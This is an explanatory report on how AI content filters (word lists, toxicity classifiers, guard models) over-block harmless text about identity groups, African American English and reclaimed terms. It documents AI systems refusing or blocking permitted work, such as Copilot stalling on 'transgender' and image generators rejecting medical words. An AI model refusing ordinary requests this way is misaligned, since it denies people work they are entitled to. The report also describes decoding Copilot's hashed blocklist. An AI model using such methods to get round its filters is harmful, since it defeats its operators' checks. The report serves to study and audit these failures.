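# Uneven blocking of identity words, dialects and reclaimed terms by AI safety filters

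## How AI safety filters decide what to block

AI safety filters are programs that decide which text a generative AI system may train on, accept from a user or show as an answer. Companies use them to keep out material such as hate speech, sexual abuse material and threats. The filters also block harmless text, and they do so unevenly. The standard example is "I'm gay". Filters often flag statements like this one because so much online text uses "gay" as an insult (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*).

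An identity term is a word that names or describes a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "white" or "deaf". Filters also make errors on African American English (AAE), a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and that some sources call African American Language or AAVE. AAE has its own grammatical rules. For example, "he be working late" means that he usually works late, because the bare "be" marks a habit.

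Reclaimed terms, which are slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud sense, are harder to filter. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), a study of the n-word, the f-word and the b-word, separates "insular" reclamation, which expresses camaraderie inside the group, from "pride" reclamation, which expresses dignity in belonging to it. Because the hostile use also persists, the same word can be a greeting or an attack, and a filter usually has no information beyond the word itself.

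### Where filtering happens

Filters can act on text at four points, the first of which is before training, when developers screen the data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes safety filtering of public datasets at this stage. It adds that screening for illegal content may include keyword rules, model-based classifiers and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes similar filtering, whose targets include pornographic and violent material. Mistakes at this stage are nearly impossible to see from outside, because nobody gets an error message when a harmless blog post is dropped from a training set.

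The next two points where a filter can act are the user's prompt, before the model answers, and the model's output, before the user reads it. Almost the same program can do both checks. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints the two versions of the instructions its experimenters gave to a set of filter models. Both list unsafe categories and demand the reply "safe" or "unsafe", and they differ only in whether the filter must judge the user's last message or the model's. Even so, developers disagree more about how to judge prompts than answers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of filter models, attributes this partly to benchmarks that let borderline prompts through on the assumption that the model will answer them safely.

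The last mechanism is refusal, in which the chatbot itself declines to answer because developers have trained it to turn down some requests. OpenAI combines this training with separate filters on inputs and outputs, an arrangement it calls "defense in depth" in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). People outside the company can't easily tell these layers apart. A user who asks for a story about two gay fathers and gets no story may have hit a prompt filter, an output filter or a refusal, and each would need a different fix.

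Developers can also use the same tool at several stages. According to the *GPT-5* system card, OpenAI helped screen GPT-5's training data with its Moderation API, which outside developers can also use to check text. If such a tool misclassifies text about some group, the errors can affect both what the model learns and what its users may later type or read.

### Three kinds of filter

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any text containing a listed word or phrase, regardless of context. Word lists are old, but companies still sell them. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)*, a documentation page for developers who build on Gemini, presents custom block lists as an option and warns that they "can lead to over-blocking". Word lists also miss a lot of hateful text, since people can be hateful without using any listed word.

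A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how rude, hateful or harmful a text is. To build one, developers write a policy, have people label thousands of examples under it, and train a model to predict the labels. OpenAI points out that the classifier is given only the examples, not the policy, so training has to recover the rule from whatever the flagged texts have in common. If hostile texts in the training set mention gay people far more often than harmless texts do, the classifier learns to treat the word "gay" as evidence of hostility.

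The system blocks a text when its score is above a threshold, which is often chosen by the customer. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works with a moderation service, a filter that a company offers for others to use. The customer sends a text, and the service returns scores for categories such as hate or threats. The customer may then delete everything above the threshold, or send the close cases to a human moderator. Two websites can therefore use the same classifier and block different things. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. The service will stay active only until 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

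Many platforms are replacing such classifiers with guard models, which are language models that judge whether a prompt or answer breaks a written safety policy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, takes the developer's policy and the text to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Developers can change what it blocks by editing the policy, whereas a classifier would need new labels and retraining.

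Not every guard model works so openly. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, compare several of them:

- Meta's Llama Guard 3 returns a "safe" or "unsafe" flag and names one of 14 hazard categories.
- Google's ShieldGemma takes a written policy and computes how probable the answer "Yes" is, as against "No", when the question is whether the text breaks that policy. Chance and Chang count anything above 0.5 as a violation, so a guard model can have a threshold as well.
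- WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, gives yes-or-no answers on whether a request is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether the response is a refusal. It does not report which part of its policy a text broke.

OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. For some subjects, the company therefore runs a small, fast classifier first and uses a reasoning model to review only the texts that the classifier flags. The second review can clear harmless texts that were wrongly flagged, but it can't catch harmful texts that the classifier missed.

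### Counting the errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the filter blocks. A false negative is a harmful text that it lets through. A filter over-blocks when its share of false positives is high and under-blocks when its share of false negatives is high. The counts below are invented.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless texts | 50 (false positives) | 950 | 1,000 |
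| Harmful texts | 80 | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%. Readers can easily confuse it with the share of blocked texts that are harmless, which is 50 out of 130, or 38%. The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the filter lets through, here 20 out of 100, or 20%.

An overall false positive rate of 5% can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 1,000 harmless texts, including 20 of the 100 that are about gay people. The false positive rate is 20% for that group and about 3% (30 out of 900) for the remaining texts. Proebsting and colleagues define the rate for a group *i* as P[Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, I = *i*], the probability that the filter flags a text (Ŷ = 1) given that the text is harmless (Y = 0) and concerns group *i*. Most fairness measures in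 this field are based on some version of this rate.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a filter judges correctly, doesn't show how many harmless texts it blocks or how many harmful ones it misses. In 2024, Hartmann and colleagues tested commercial services on ToxiGen, a largely machine-written set of statements about minority groups, using a sample in which half were hateful. Google's text moderation service was right 62.7% of the time and Perspective API 61.6%. But Google's service flagged 39.1% of the harmless statements and missed 35.5% of the hateful ones, while Perspective flagged 1.2% and missed 75.4%. Thresholds may explain part of such a difference, because lowering a threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

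All of these figures assume that someone has already labeled the texts as harmless or harmful. That is easy for "I'm gay" but harder for reclaimed terms. When Chance and colleagues asked members of the targeted communities to judge posts containing slurs, the annotators frequently disagreed with one another, so a false positive rate for reclaimed speech is only as reliable as the labels used to calculate it.

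### Three senses of "inconsistent"

People who complain that filters are inconsistent may mean quite different things.

Uneven blocking may mean that a filter treats groups differently. Proebsting and colleagues audited five moderation services and found that text about most of the nine identity groups they studied was more likely than other text to be wrongly flagged. The exceptions were text about straight people and Christians. Equal treatment isn't enough, though, because a filter could block "I am gay" and "I am straight" equally often and still be useless.

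A filter may also treat different words for the same group differently. Hartmann and colleagues swapped only the identity terms in sentences and subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's, so a negative result means the service rated the minority version as more hateful. The average was −0.24 for "Gay" and −0.05 for "LGBTQ+". An auditor who tests only one respectable label per group can therefore miss most of the problem. Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025), in *SLAyiNG*, collected harmless real-world uses of queer slang and found that hate speech detectors rated terms from African American and Latine communities as more toxic than slang with no specified ethnicity.

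Finally, *different filters* may score the same text differently. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups through seven systems. Some sentences paired praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave these sentences hate scores between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service gave them scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the systems' verdicts that OpenAI's service flagged text scoring above about 0.40 and Mistral's flagged text above about 0.63.

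Such disagreement is sometimes acceptable. Fasching and Lelkes themselves class those sentences as implicit hate, and a children's homework site and a history archive may reasonably want different rules about slurs. The disagreement becomes a problem when nobody chose it and whether a person's post is removed depends on which vendor the platform happened to hire.

### Four harmless sentences

The verdicts and scores in the following example are invented. One filter is a word list that contains the n-word and also "gay", which somebody added to keep out pornography. The other two are a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.70 and a guard model whose policy forbids attacks on people for their race or sexual orientation. The caption would print the slur in full.

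| Sentence | Word list | Toxicity classifier | Guard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a gay man." | Blocks | 0.78, blocks | Passes |
| "I am a straight man." | Passes | 0.35, passes | Passes |
| "He be working late, so we finna eat." | Passes | 0.64, passes | Passes |
| "Letter to the school, 1957. The writer calls the new pupils 'n-words'." | Blocks | 0.93, blocks | Depends on the policy |

The first two sentences are a counterfactual pair, meaning two texts that are identical except for the group they name. The word list blocks only one of them because it contains "gay" but not "straight". It would let "I am a homosexual man" through, though the meaning is the same. The classifier treats the two sentences differently because its training examples contained many insults with "gay" and few with "straight".

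The AAE sentence ("finna" means "about to") contains nothing on the list, and it narrowly passes the classifier too. A customer who lowered the threshold to 0.60 for a stricter site would start blocking this remark about dinner, and would probably never find out, because nothing in the setting mentions dialect. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would allow "I am a gay man" but also let more real abuse through, and the caption would still be blocked.

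A written policy should help most with the caption, because the museum is only quoting the letter-writer's slur, but much depends on the policy's wording. ShieldGemma's hate speech policy explicitly names racial slurs, and a model that applied it literally would block the caption. The sample policy in *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of language models as judges, includes a note that "direct quotes for analysis" are not inherently toxic, so the caption should pass. In practice, a model may still block it. Llama Guard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes" people, which on a faithful reading excludes friendly use of a reclaimed term, yet Chance and Chang found that the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and the f-word at high rates.

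## Lists of banned words in AI products

A word-list filter splits a text into words, puts them into a standard form, looks each one up on the list and acts if it finds a match, all without using a model. People decide how each step works, and choices that look purely technical can block one group's words while letting another's through.

### From a text to a block

Most programs split English text into words at spaces and punctuation marks, but not all of them split at hyphens or underscores. In "a Muslim-owned bakery", one program finds the word "Muslim" and another finds only "Muslim-owned", which is probably not on any list of banned words. Programmers use labels such as "trans_date" for the date of a transaction, and a filter that splits at underscores will find the word "trans" there. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so it needs a different method.

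The program then normalises the words. It usually changes capitals to small letters and may also strip accents or merge spellings. The developer decides whether it treats singular and plural as one word. Amazon's word filter ignores capitals but matches only whole words, so an entry for "competitor" misses "competitors", according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of study notes. If a list contained "lesbian" but not "lesbians", such a filter would block "I'm a lesbian" and pass "Lesbians welcome". The Markup (2021), a news site that investigates technology companies, found this weakness in Google's list of hate terms for its advertising tool, which often blocked one form of a term but not another.

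A program can match text against a list of banned words narrowly or broadly. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) found three kinds of matching in a tool that advertisers use to search for YouTube videos to advertise on. Google blocked "Black power" as a phrase. It blocked "Muslim" wherever the word appeared, including in "Muslim fashion". It blocked the letters "sex" even in the middle of a longer word, a rule that would also block "Essex". A list can therefore include terms for two groups but block one group's far more often, because it matches that group's entry more broadly.

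None of these rules can distinguish between two meanings of a word. "Black" can mean a colour or a people, and "sperm" appears in biology lessons as well as in pornography. A wide rule makes the problem worse because it also matches words that contain the listed letters.

Systems respond to a match in very different ways. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, the service rejects the whole prompt and returns an error that includes the name of the matching list but not the word. Other systems silently drop the text, as the developers of the C4 training corpus did with whole web pages. The harshest response is to lock the user out for a while, so someone who innocently repeats a banned word can lose access to the product.

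The lists also cover languages unevenly. Microsoft's ready-made profanity list for its AI platform is in English. A post on Microsoft's community site shows a custom Chinese list catching a term that the built-in checks for hate, profanity and self-harm had all passed. An English-only list wrongly blocks mostly English speakers and gives speakers of other languages less protection from abuse.

### The GitHub Copilot list

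The words on a list matter more than the procedure, and companies rarely publish them. One of the few lists that outsiders have decoded came with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Its 1,170 entries stopped Copilot from responding to some prompts and showing some suggestions. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist", according to NYU's *Banned*, a summary of research by the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt.

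GitHub had stored the list as hashes, which are numbers computed from words by a formula that can't be directly reversed. A program can check text against hashes without containing a readable list of slurs. *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2021) provides an add-on for decoding the hashes with John the Ripper, a program that security researchers use to guess passwords. The add-on computes the hash of a candidate word and checks whether it is on Copilot's list.

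The formula starts from the number 352,960,512. For each character, it multiplies the running number by 33, combines the result with the character's code using the bitwise operation XOR, and keeps the last 32 bits. The word "copilot" becomes e2ff5182 in hexadecimal.

A 32-bit hash has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so unrelated strings sometimes share one. With 1,170 hashes on the list, a million random guesses would produce about 0.3 accidental matches, and a billion would produce about 270. A match with an ordinary dictionary word like "socialist" is therefore very strong evidence that the word is on the list, while a match with an obscure string found after billions of guesses is much weaker.

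None of the five words above is a slur. Dolan-Gavitt thought that some entries seemed meant more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users from offensive text, and that is the most natural reading. If a coding assistant finishes a sentence about Palestine with something ugly, a screenshot may go viral, and an easy way to prevent that is to never finish such sentences.

The blocking affected programmers who had ordinary reasons to write about people. In a later bug report on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user wrote that Copilot shut down on files containing words such as "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because the behavior was unexpected and undocumented. Another programmer replied that age and gender were basic data in the fashion industry and had nothing to do with politics. Some users also reported trouble with names beginning with "trans_",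 while others saw no such problem. Part of that disagreement may come from confusing Copilot's chat assistant with its autocomplete, which behaves differently.

The most careful test is in *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?*, an undated blog post by an R programmer. The programmer made a table of five Canadian cities and asked Copilot to help write one small function for each column. Copilot wrote the functions for population, age and income without stalling. For the percentage of immigrants, it stalled at the three places where "immigrant" or "immigrants" should have come next. It then wrote the function for university graduates correctly, but stalled at the same three places on "transgender".

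As a check, the programmer asked for the percentage of data scientists, a figure that Canadian censuses don't collect, and Copilot had no difficulty. This is a single informal test, but it makes it unlikely that Copilot failed simply because it had seen less code about immigrants than about income. The filter seems to have acted only when Copilot was about to produce the words "immigrant" or "transgender", because the table in the prompt already contained both and Copilot still completed the other functions. The bug report, however, describes Copilot ceasing to work in whole files, which points to a filter on prompts as well.

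GitHub's public explanations are more general. In the guide *How GitHub Copilot handles data*, GitHub vice-president Salva writes that the company tests prompts and responses for "toxic language" such as hate speech and sexual content. If a response fails, GitHub cuts it short or discards it. Programmers can't tell a discarded suggestion from no suggestion, which may be why people describe Copilot as stuck or hesitant.

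It is unclear whether the list is still in use in 2026. GitHub's *Application card* for Copilot's inline suggestions describes filters that detect and block harmful or offensive content, but it doesn't mention a word list. GitHub may have kept the list or switched to a classifier that blocks some of the same subjects.

### Lists in advertising and social media

The best evidence that lists of banned words block one term but allow a comparable one comes from Google's advertising tool. The tool isn't a generative AI product, but it also uses such a list. The Markup's reporters found that an undocumented interface in the tool responded differently to blocked terms than to gibberish, so they could distinguish a ban from a search that found no videos.

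Four advocacy groups suggested 175 terms related to racial and social justice, and The Markup cut these down to 62. In November 2020 Google fully blocked 17 of them and partly blocked another three, or 32% in all. That percentage says little about unequal treatment, because the sample contained only one side's vocabulary. The comparison with matching terms is more informative:

| Search term | November 2020 | April 2021 |
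|---|---|---|
| "Black Lives Matter" | Blocked | Blocked |
| "White lives matter" | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Black power" | Blocked | Blocked |
| "White power" | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Muslim fashion" | Blocked | Blocked |
| "Christian fashion" | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Abolish ICE" | Allowed | Blocked |
| "Abolish the police" | Allowed | Allowed |

The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) cites a Google policy against targeting ads by "identity and belief", partly because advertisers could use such categories to stigmatize people. That policy could justify Google's blocking of "Muslim", "Jewish", "Christian" and "Buddhist" as single words, but it can't explain why advertisers could search for "Christian fashion" and not "Muslim fashion". Google told The Verge that other checks had kept any ads from running against the hate terms, Input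 reported. The block on "Black Lives Matter" also affected videos by some of the movement's critics, including one by the conservative group PragerU.

Between the two dates, Google made its treatment of the pairs consistent by blocking the terms it had previously allowed. It also blocked 32 more of the 62 terms, including "civil rights", "queer" and "Black excellence". The share of blocked terms rose to 83.9%. A test that only checked whether matching terms were treated alike would show an improvement, even though advertisers could now find fewer of the harmless videos. The list was still erratic, since it allowed "hijab fashion".

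Google also made the response for newly blocked terms look the same as the response for gibberish, which removed the signal the investigation had relied on.

TikTok had a similar problem in its Creator Marketplace, a site where video creators find sponsors. In July 2021 Ziggi Tyler, a Black creator, found that the site blocked "Black people", "Black success", "Pro-Black" and "I am a Black man" in a profile. Smith (2021) reported in *TikTok's algorithm misreads creator's pro-Black profile as a threat* that it allowed "Pro-white" and "supporting white supremacy". According to The Daily Dot, it also allowed "I am a neo-nazi".

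TikTok apologized and said it had fixed the error. TheGrio's *TikTok algorithm stops user from posting about BLM in viral video* (2021) quotes the company's explanation that it had mistakenly set its hate speech protections "to flag phrases without respect to word order". If a list contained "hate Black people", for example, a filter that ignored word order would also match "Black people hate waiting in line". But this doesn't fully account for what Tyler found. "Black success" is only two words long, so either something else in the profile completed the match or the list had a very odd entry. Word order also doesn't explain why the filter allowed "supporting white supremacy".

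### Prompt filters in image generators

Companies that run image generators have used lists of banned words to guard against what their models might draw. In early 2023 Midjourney banned words for the reproductive system from prompts, including "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix", "uterine" and "sperm". PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) describes the ban as a temporary measure to stop people from making shocking or gory images.

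Most of the medical terms that Midjourney blocked concerned women's bodies. It allowed "liver" and "kidney". The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) found that it also allowed "stethoscope" but blocked "speculum", the instrument doctors use for gynecological examinations. Other blocked words included "abortion", "condom" and "IUD". Midjourney also turned away Julia Rockwell, a data analyst who wanted a fun picture of a placenta as a present for a friend who studies the organ.

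Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies could reduce sexualized output by cleaning or balancing the training images, but that this was expensive and slow. They chose instead to "lock down the prompts", which he thinks produces many false positives and false negatives. If a model tends to draw women's bodies as pornography, banning the word "cervix" blocks medical images without changing that tendency.

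In September 2023, Microsoft's image generator (known as Bing Image Creator and Copilot Designer) refused "Julius Caesar" and "Marcus Aurelius" but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius", according to 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?*. It also accepted prompts naming Nero and Caligula. The filter appears to have matched exact phrases, but Microsoft didn't confirm this. The company said only that it was taking "a measured approach" and might block prompts that didn't seem harmful.

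In March 2024, a Microsoft employee, Shane Jones, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about disturbing images from the company's AI image generator. Microsoft then added "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" to its blocked terms, as The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported. "Four twenty" is slang for cannabis, but it's also a time of day. Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments", according to GZERO Media. Blocking both "pro choice" and "pro life" is even-handed, but it also stops students on either side from using those terms to make a poster for a meeting.

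The form of an identity term also mattered. That same year the tool refused "jew boss" but accepted "jewish boss", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's Copilot image tool generates ugly Jewish stereotypes*. A plausible reason is that putting "Jew" directly before a noun is often insulting. A list can capture this kind of distinction if someone thinks of it for each group.

Strange refusals don't always come from a word list. Windows Latest (2024) reported in December that "Short black hair" triggered content warnings in prompts for anime pictures. The word "black" may have been responsible, or the system may have flagged something in the image. In another case, Bing drew a "photorealistic image of a man" but refused the same request for a woman. The message in AIPressRoom's *Bing's AI Refuses to Generate Photorealistic Images of Women* was "Unsafe image content detected", which suggests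 that a separate program had checked the finished picture and that removing "woman" from a word list would not have fixed the problem.

### What vendors offer in 2026

The big cloud companies still sell word lists with their AI platforms, mostly as an extra layer that the customer fills in. Amazon's word filter can check both prompts and responses. Customers can add up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, according to the AWS documentation page *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. They can also switch on a profanity list that Amazon maintains and updates. This is the only ready-made list, according to AWS's *GuardrailManagedWords*, and customers can choose to block a match or take no action. AWS describes the word filter alongside content filters and "denied topics", not as its main defense against hate speech, and suggests using it for things like competitors'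 names.

Microsoft's system is more flexible. According to Microsoft, customers can enter either plain terms or regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many forms of a word, and apply them to prompts and answers. A customer could use a pattern to cover a plural or exclude a harmless longer word, but a carelessly written pattern could block every word that contains "trans". Microsoft also includes blocklists, alongside filtering models, in the default safety settings for OpenAI models on its platform. When Sadiq (2025) asked on Microsoft's forum whether its separate Content Safety service had a default blocklist, a moderator answered that it didn't.

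Google offers custom lists too, so customers of all three vendors now bear much of the responsibility for over-blocking. Two companies may buy the same filter from Amazon, and one may add "gay" and "Muslim" to its list to avoid controversy. An auditor who tests only Amazon's own filters will miss the blocking caused by those added words.

### Why lists survive

Lists remain popular partly because looking up a few hundred words takes a tiny fraction of the computing that a guard model needs. A company can also add a term within minutes of a scandal. Lists are predictable, since the same text gets the same result until somebody edits the list or the matching rule, whereas a change to a classifier's training data can change how it classifies thousands of unrelated sentences. For some jobs a list is the right tool. If a bank doesn't want its chatbot to mention a competitor, any use of the name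 is a problem and context hardly matters.

People can also inspect a list, at least in principle. An editor from an affected group could read 1,170 entries in an afternoon and ask why "Palestine" is there, which nobody can do with the millions of numbers inside a classifier. Midjourney showed users the banned word in its error message. But companies often make inspection harder. GitHub stored its list as hashes, and Google made its new blocks look like searches with no results. Nandini Jammi, who advises companies on where their ads appear, told The Markup that people can't challenge such decisions because they can't see them.

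Banned-word lists are hardest to justify for identity terms, because a word such as "Muslim" appears in so many harmless texts that its presence is almost no evidence of hate. Companies also tend to add terms in response to their latest embarrassment, which is why "pro choice" and "four twenty" were blocked in the same week. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept in 2023 that the company was testing algorithms that would be "much smarter" and wouldn't rely on banned words.

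## Why trained classifiers react to identity words

Many toxicity classifiers have treated the word "gay" almost as if it were on a list of banned words. They contain no such list, so in principle they can pass "I am a gay man" and block an insult that uses the same word. Researchers understand the cause of this fairly well, largely because Jigsaw published an analysis of Perspective API's mistakes.

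### The early failures of Perspective API

Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017 and tested it with The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

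Later that year, Wired published a map of online trolling based on Perspective's scores, which ranked Vermont as the state with the most toxic commenters. Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, tried the tool to see what it counted as toxic. Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, while "I am a man" scored very low. Of the self-descriptions West tried, "I am a woman who is deaf" scored highest. Engadget's reporter got 77% for "I am a black trans woman with HIV" and 95% for "People will die if they kill Obamacare". The Obamacare sentence names no group, so the tool probably scored words like "die" and "kill" too high as well.

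AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* later tested a sentence with no opinion in it. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, and the same sentence with "French man" scored 3%. The two versions differ in both gender and origin, so the test can't show which word made the difference.

Jigsaw replied that Perspective was a work in progress and that it expected false positives. *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (Roberts, 2017) reports a more useful explanation from a person familiar with the company, who said that comments containing such phrases were very likely to contain swear words or other offensive language.

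### How a word becomes evidence

Jigsaw researchers Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) quantified this explanation in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles, and counted how often identity terms appeared in toxic comments and in all comments. The last column below is this report's own calculation from those counts and the 9.6% share of toxic comments in their test set.

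| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Implied chance that a comment with the term is toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 24% |
| transgender | 0.04% | 0.02% | 19% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| white | 0.90% | 0.70% | 12% |
| islam | 0.10% | 0.08% | 12% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
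| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

For "gay", the calculation is 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 0.576, or roughly 370 toxic comments with the word and 270 harmless ones in a training set of this size. The figures for rare terms are rough because they are based on only a few comments.

A simple word-count model shows how this turns into a block. The model starts with the odds that any comment is toxic, which are 0.096 ÷ 0.904, or 0.106. For each word in the text, it then multiplies the odds by how much more often that word appears in toxic comments than in harmless ones:

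odds that the text is toxic = 0.106 × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

"Gay" appears in 3% of toxic comments and about 0.23% of harmless ones, so its ratio is 12.8. The ratio for "lesbian" is 3.0. Suppose "hate" has a ratio of 2 (an invented figure) and all other words are neutral.

| Text | Odds | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a tall man" | 0.106 | 10% |
| "I am a tall man and I hate Mondays" | 0.21 | 18% |
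| "I am a gay man" | 1.36 | 58% |
| "I am a gay man and I hate Mondays" | 2.72 | 73% |
| "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" | 4.04 | 80% |

A filter with a 70% threshold would allow the tall man's complaint about Mondays but block the gay man's, along with the festival announcement. Perspective once gave that announcement a score of 0.82, according to Jigsaw slides published by Data Council. The word-count model's score is close to that partly by luck, since the model treats "gay" and "lesbian" as two independent pieces of evidence when people often write them together.

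Jigsaw scales Perspective's scores against a collection in which half the texts are toxic, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). A score of 0.87 therefore doesn't mean that 87% of such comments on a real website are abusive. If the word-count model also starts from even odds, it gives the word "gay" alone a score of 93%.

The classifier that Dixon and colleagues studied was a convolutional neural network, which does more than count words. It processes short runs of neighbouring words, so it could in principle distinguish "I am gay" from "you're so gay". But training changes a model only where the model makes mistakes on its training examples. If few harmless comments in those examples contain "gay", a model that treats the word itself as toxic makes few mistakes, so training does little to teach it the difference.

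Ordinary testing doesn't catch this. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) explains that developers usually take the test comments from the same skewed collection as the training comments, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw's model did well on its test data before users found the problem.

### Why some groups fare worse than others

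The most obvious reason is that people attack some groups more often. For *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues had people label 1.8 million comments from online forums. Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28% of those that mentioned gay people.

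Friendly or neutral mentions can also be too rare to correct the model. Hutchinson (2018), in *Fairness matters*, calls this "insufficient diversity in the training data". Rarity may explain why the table of frequencies doesn't predict the scores for "bisexual" and "heterosexual". Based on those frequencies, both words should look safer than an average word. Yet going by Borkan and colleagues' results, Perspective's first version scored a harmless test sentence with "bisexual" higher than a harmless sentence about another group about 85% of the time. For "heterosexual", the figure was about 87%.

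A likely reason is that neural networks represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. Dixon and colleagues' training set contained only about 40 comments with "bisexual", too few to teach the model much, so it may have relied on what it had learned about "homosexual". People also rarely write "heterosexual" unless they are arguing about sexuality, and 23% of the forum comments that mentioned heterosexual people were toxic. The everyday word "straight" scored lower than average, perhaps because it also appears in phrases like "straight line".

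Such associations may also come from text that nobody has rated for toxicity. The 2017 ConceptNet blog post *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reported that Perspective gave "Hello, my name is Emily" a toxicity score of 4% and gave higher scores to names less common among white Americans. The post attributed this to word representations learned from large amounts of general text. That was a guess from outside the company, but it would explain how a classifier could give a name a higher toxicity score even though the name rarely appears in insults.

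The way researchers collect training data often makes the skew worse. Abuse is a small share of what people write, so a random sample contains little of it, and many researchers search for slurs or heated topics instead. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) examined three datasets and found a far higher share of offensive posts in all of them than on social media generally. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts containing "Muslim" on a site are hateful. A search for common insults might find 800 of the hateful posts and only 200 of the harmless ones. Of the posts containing the word, 80% would then be hateful in the dataset, compared with 10% on the site. *Confronting Abusive Language Online* (2020), a survey of the field, describes this kind of distortion as a frequent source of bias in detectors.

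Real datasets can be just as lopsided. In their audit of commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues found that 85% of the sentences containing neutral identity words in HateXplain, a widely used hate speech dataset, were labeled "hate". They also cite a finding that a single author wrote 90% of the racist tweets in another well-known dataset. A classifier trained on those tweets may learn that author's vocabulary as much as it learns to recognize racism. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) showed that classifiers score much lower in realistic tests than on popular datasets, and that the bias is most noticeable in datasets built with focused sampling.

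Comment length also affects the score. In the word-count model, the other words in a long comment can offset the word "gay". Three words that are each half as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones would lower the score from 58% to about 15%. "I am a gay man" contains no such words. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so classifiers learn to associate brevity with toxicity. Borkan and colleagues found the bias strongest in comments under 100 characters. In Perspective's first version, the scores of harmless short comments about gay people overlapped almost completely with those of toxic ones.

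### Disability and mental illness

A word can pick up bad associations without being used as an insult. In *Social Biases in NLP Models as Barriers for Persons with Disabilities*, Hutchinson, Prabhakaran and colleagues at Google (2020) tested Perspective on plain sentences. "I am a person" got a toxicity score of 0.08 and "I am a tall person" got 0.03, but the score was 0.39 for "a blind person", 0.44 for "a deaf person" and 0.62 for "a person with mental illness". Even a statement of support scored higher when it mentioned mental illness, with 0.54 for "I will fight for people with mental illnesses" and 0.14 for "I will fight for people".

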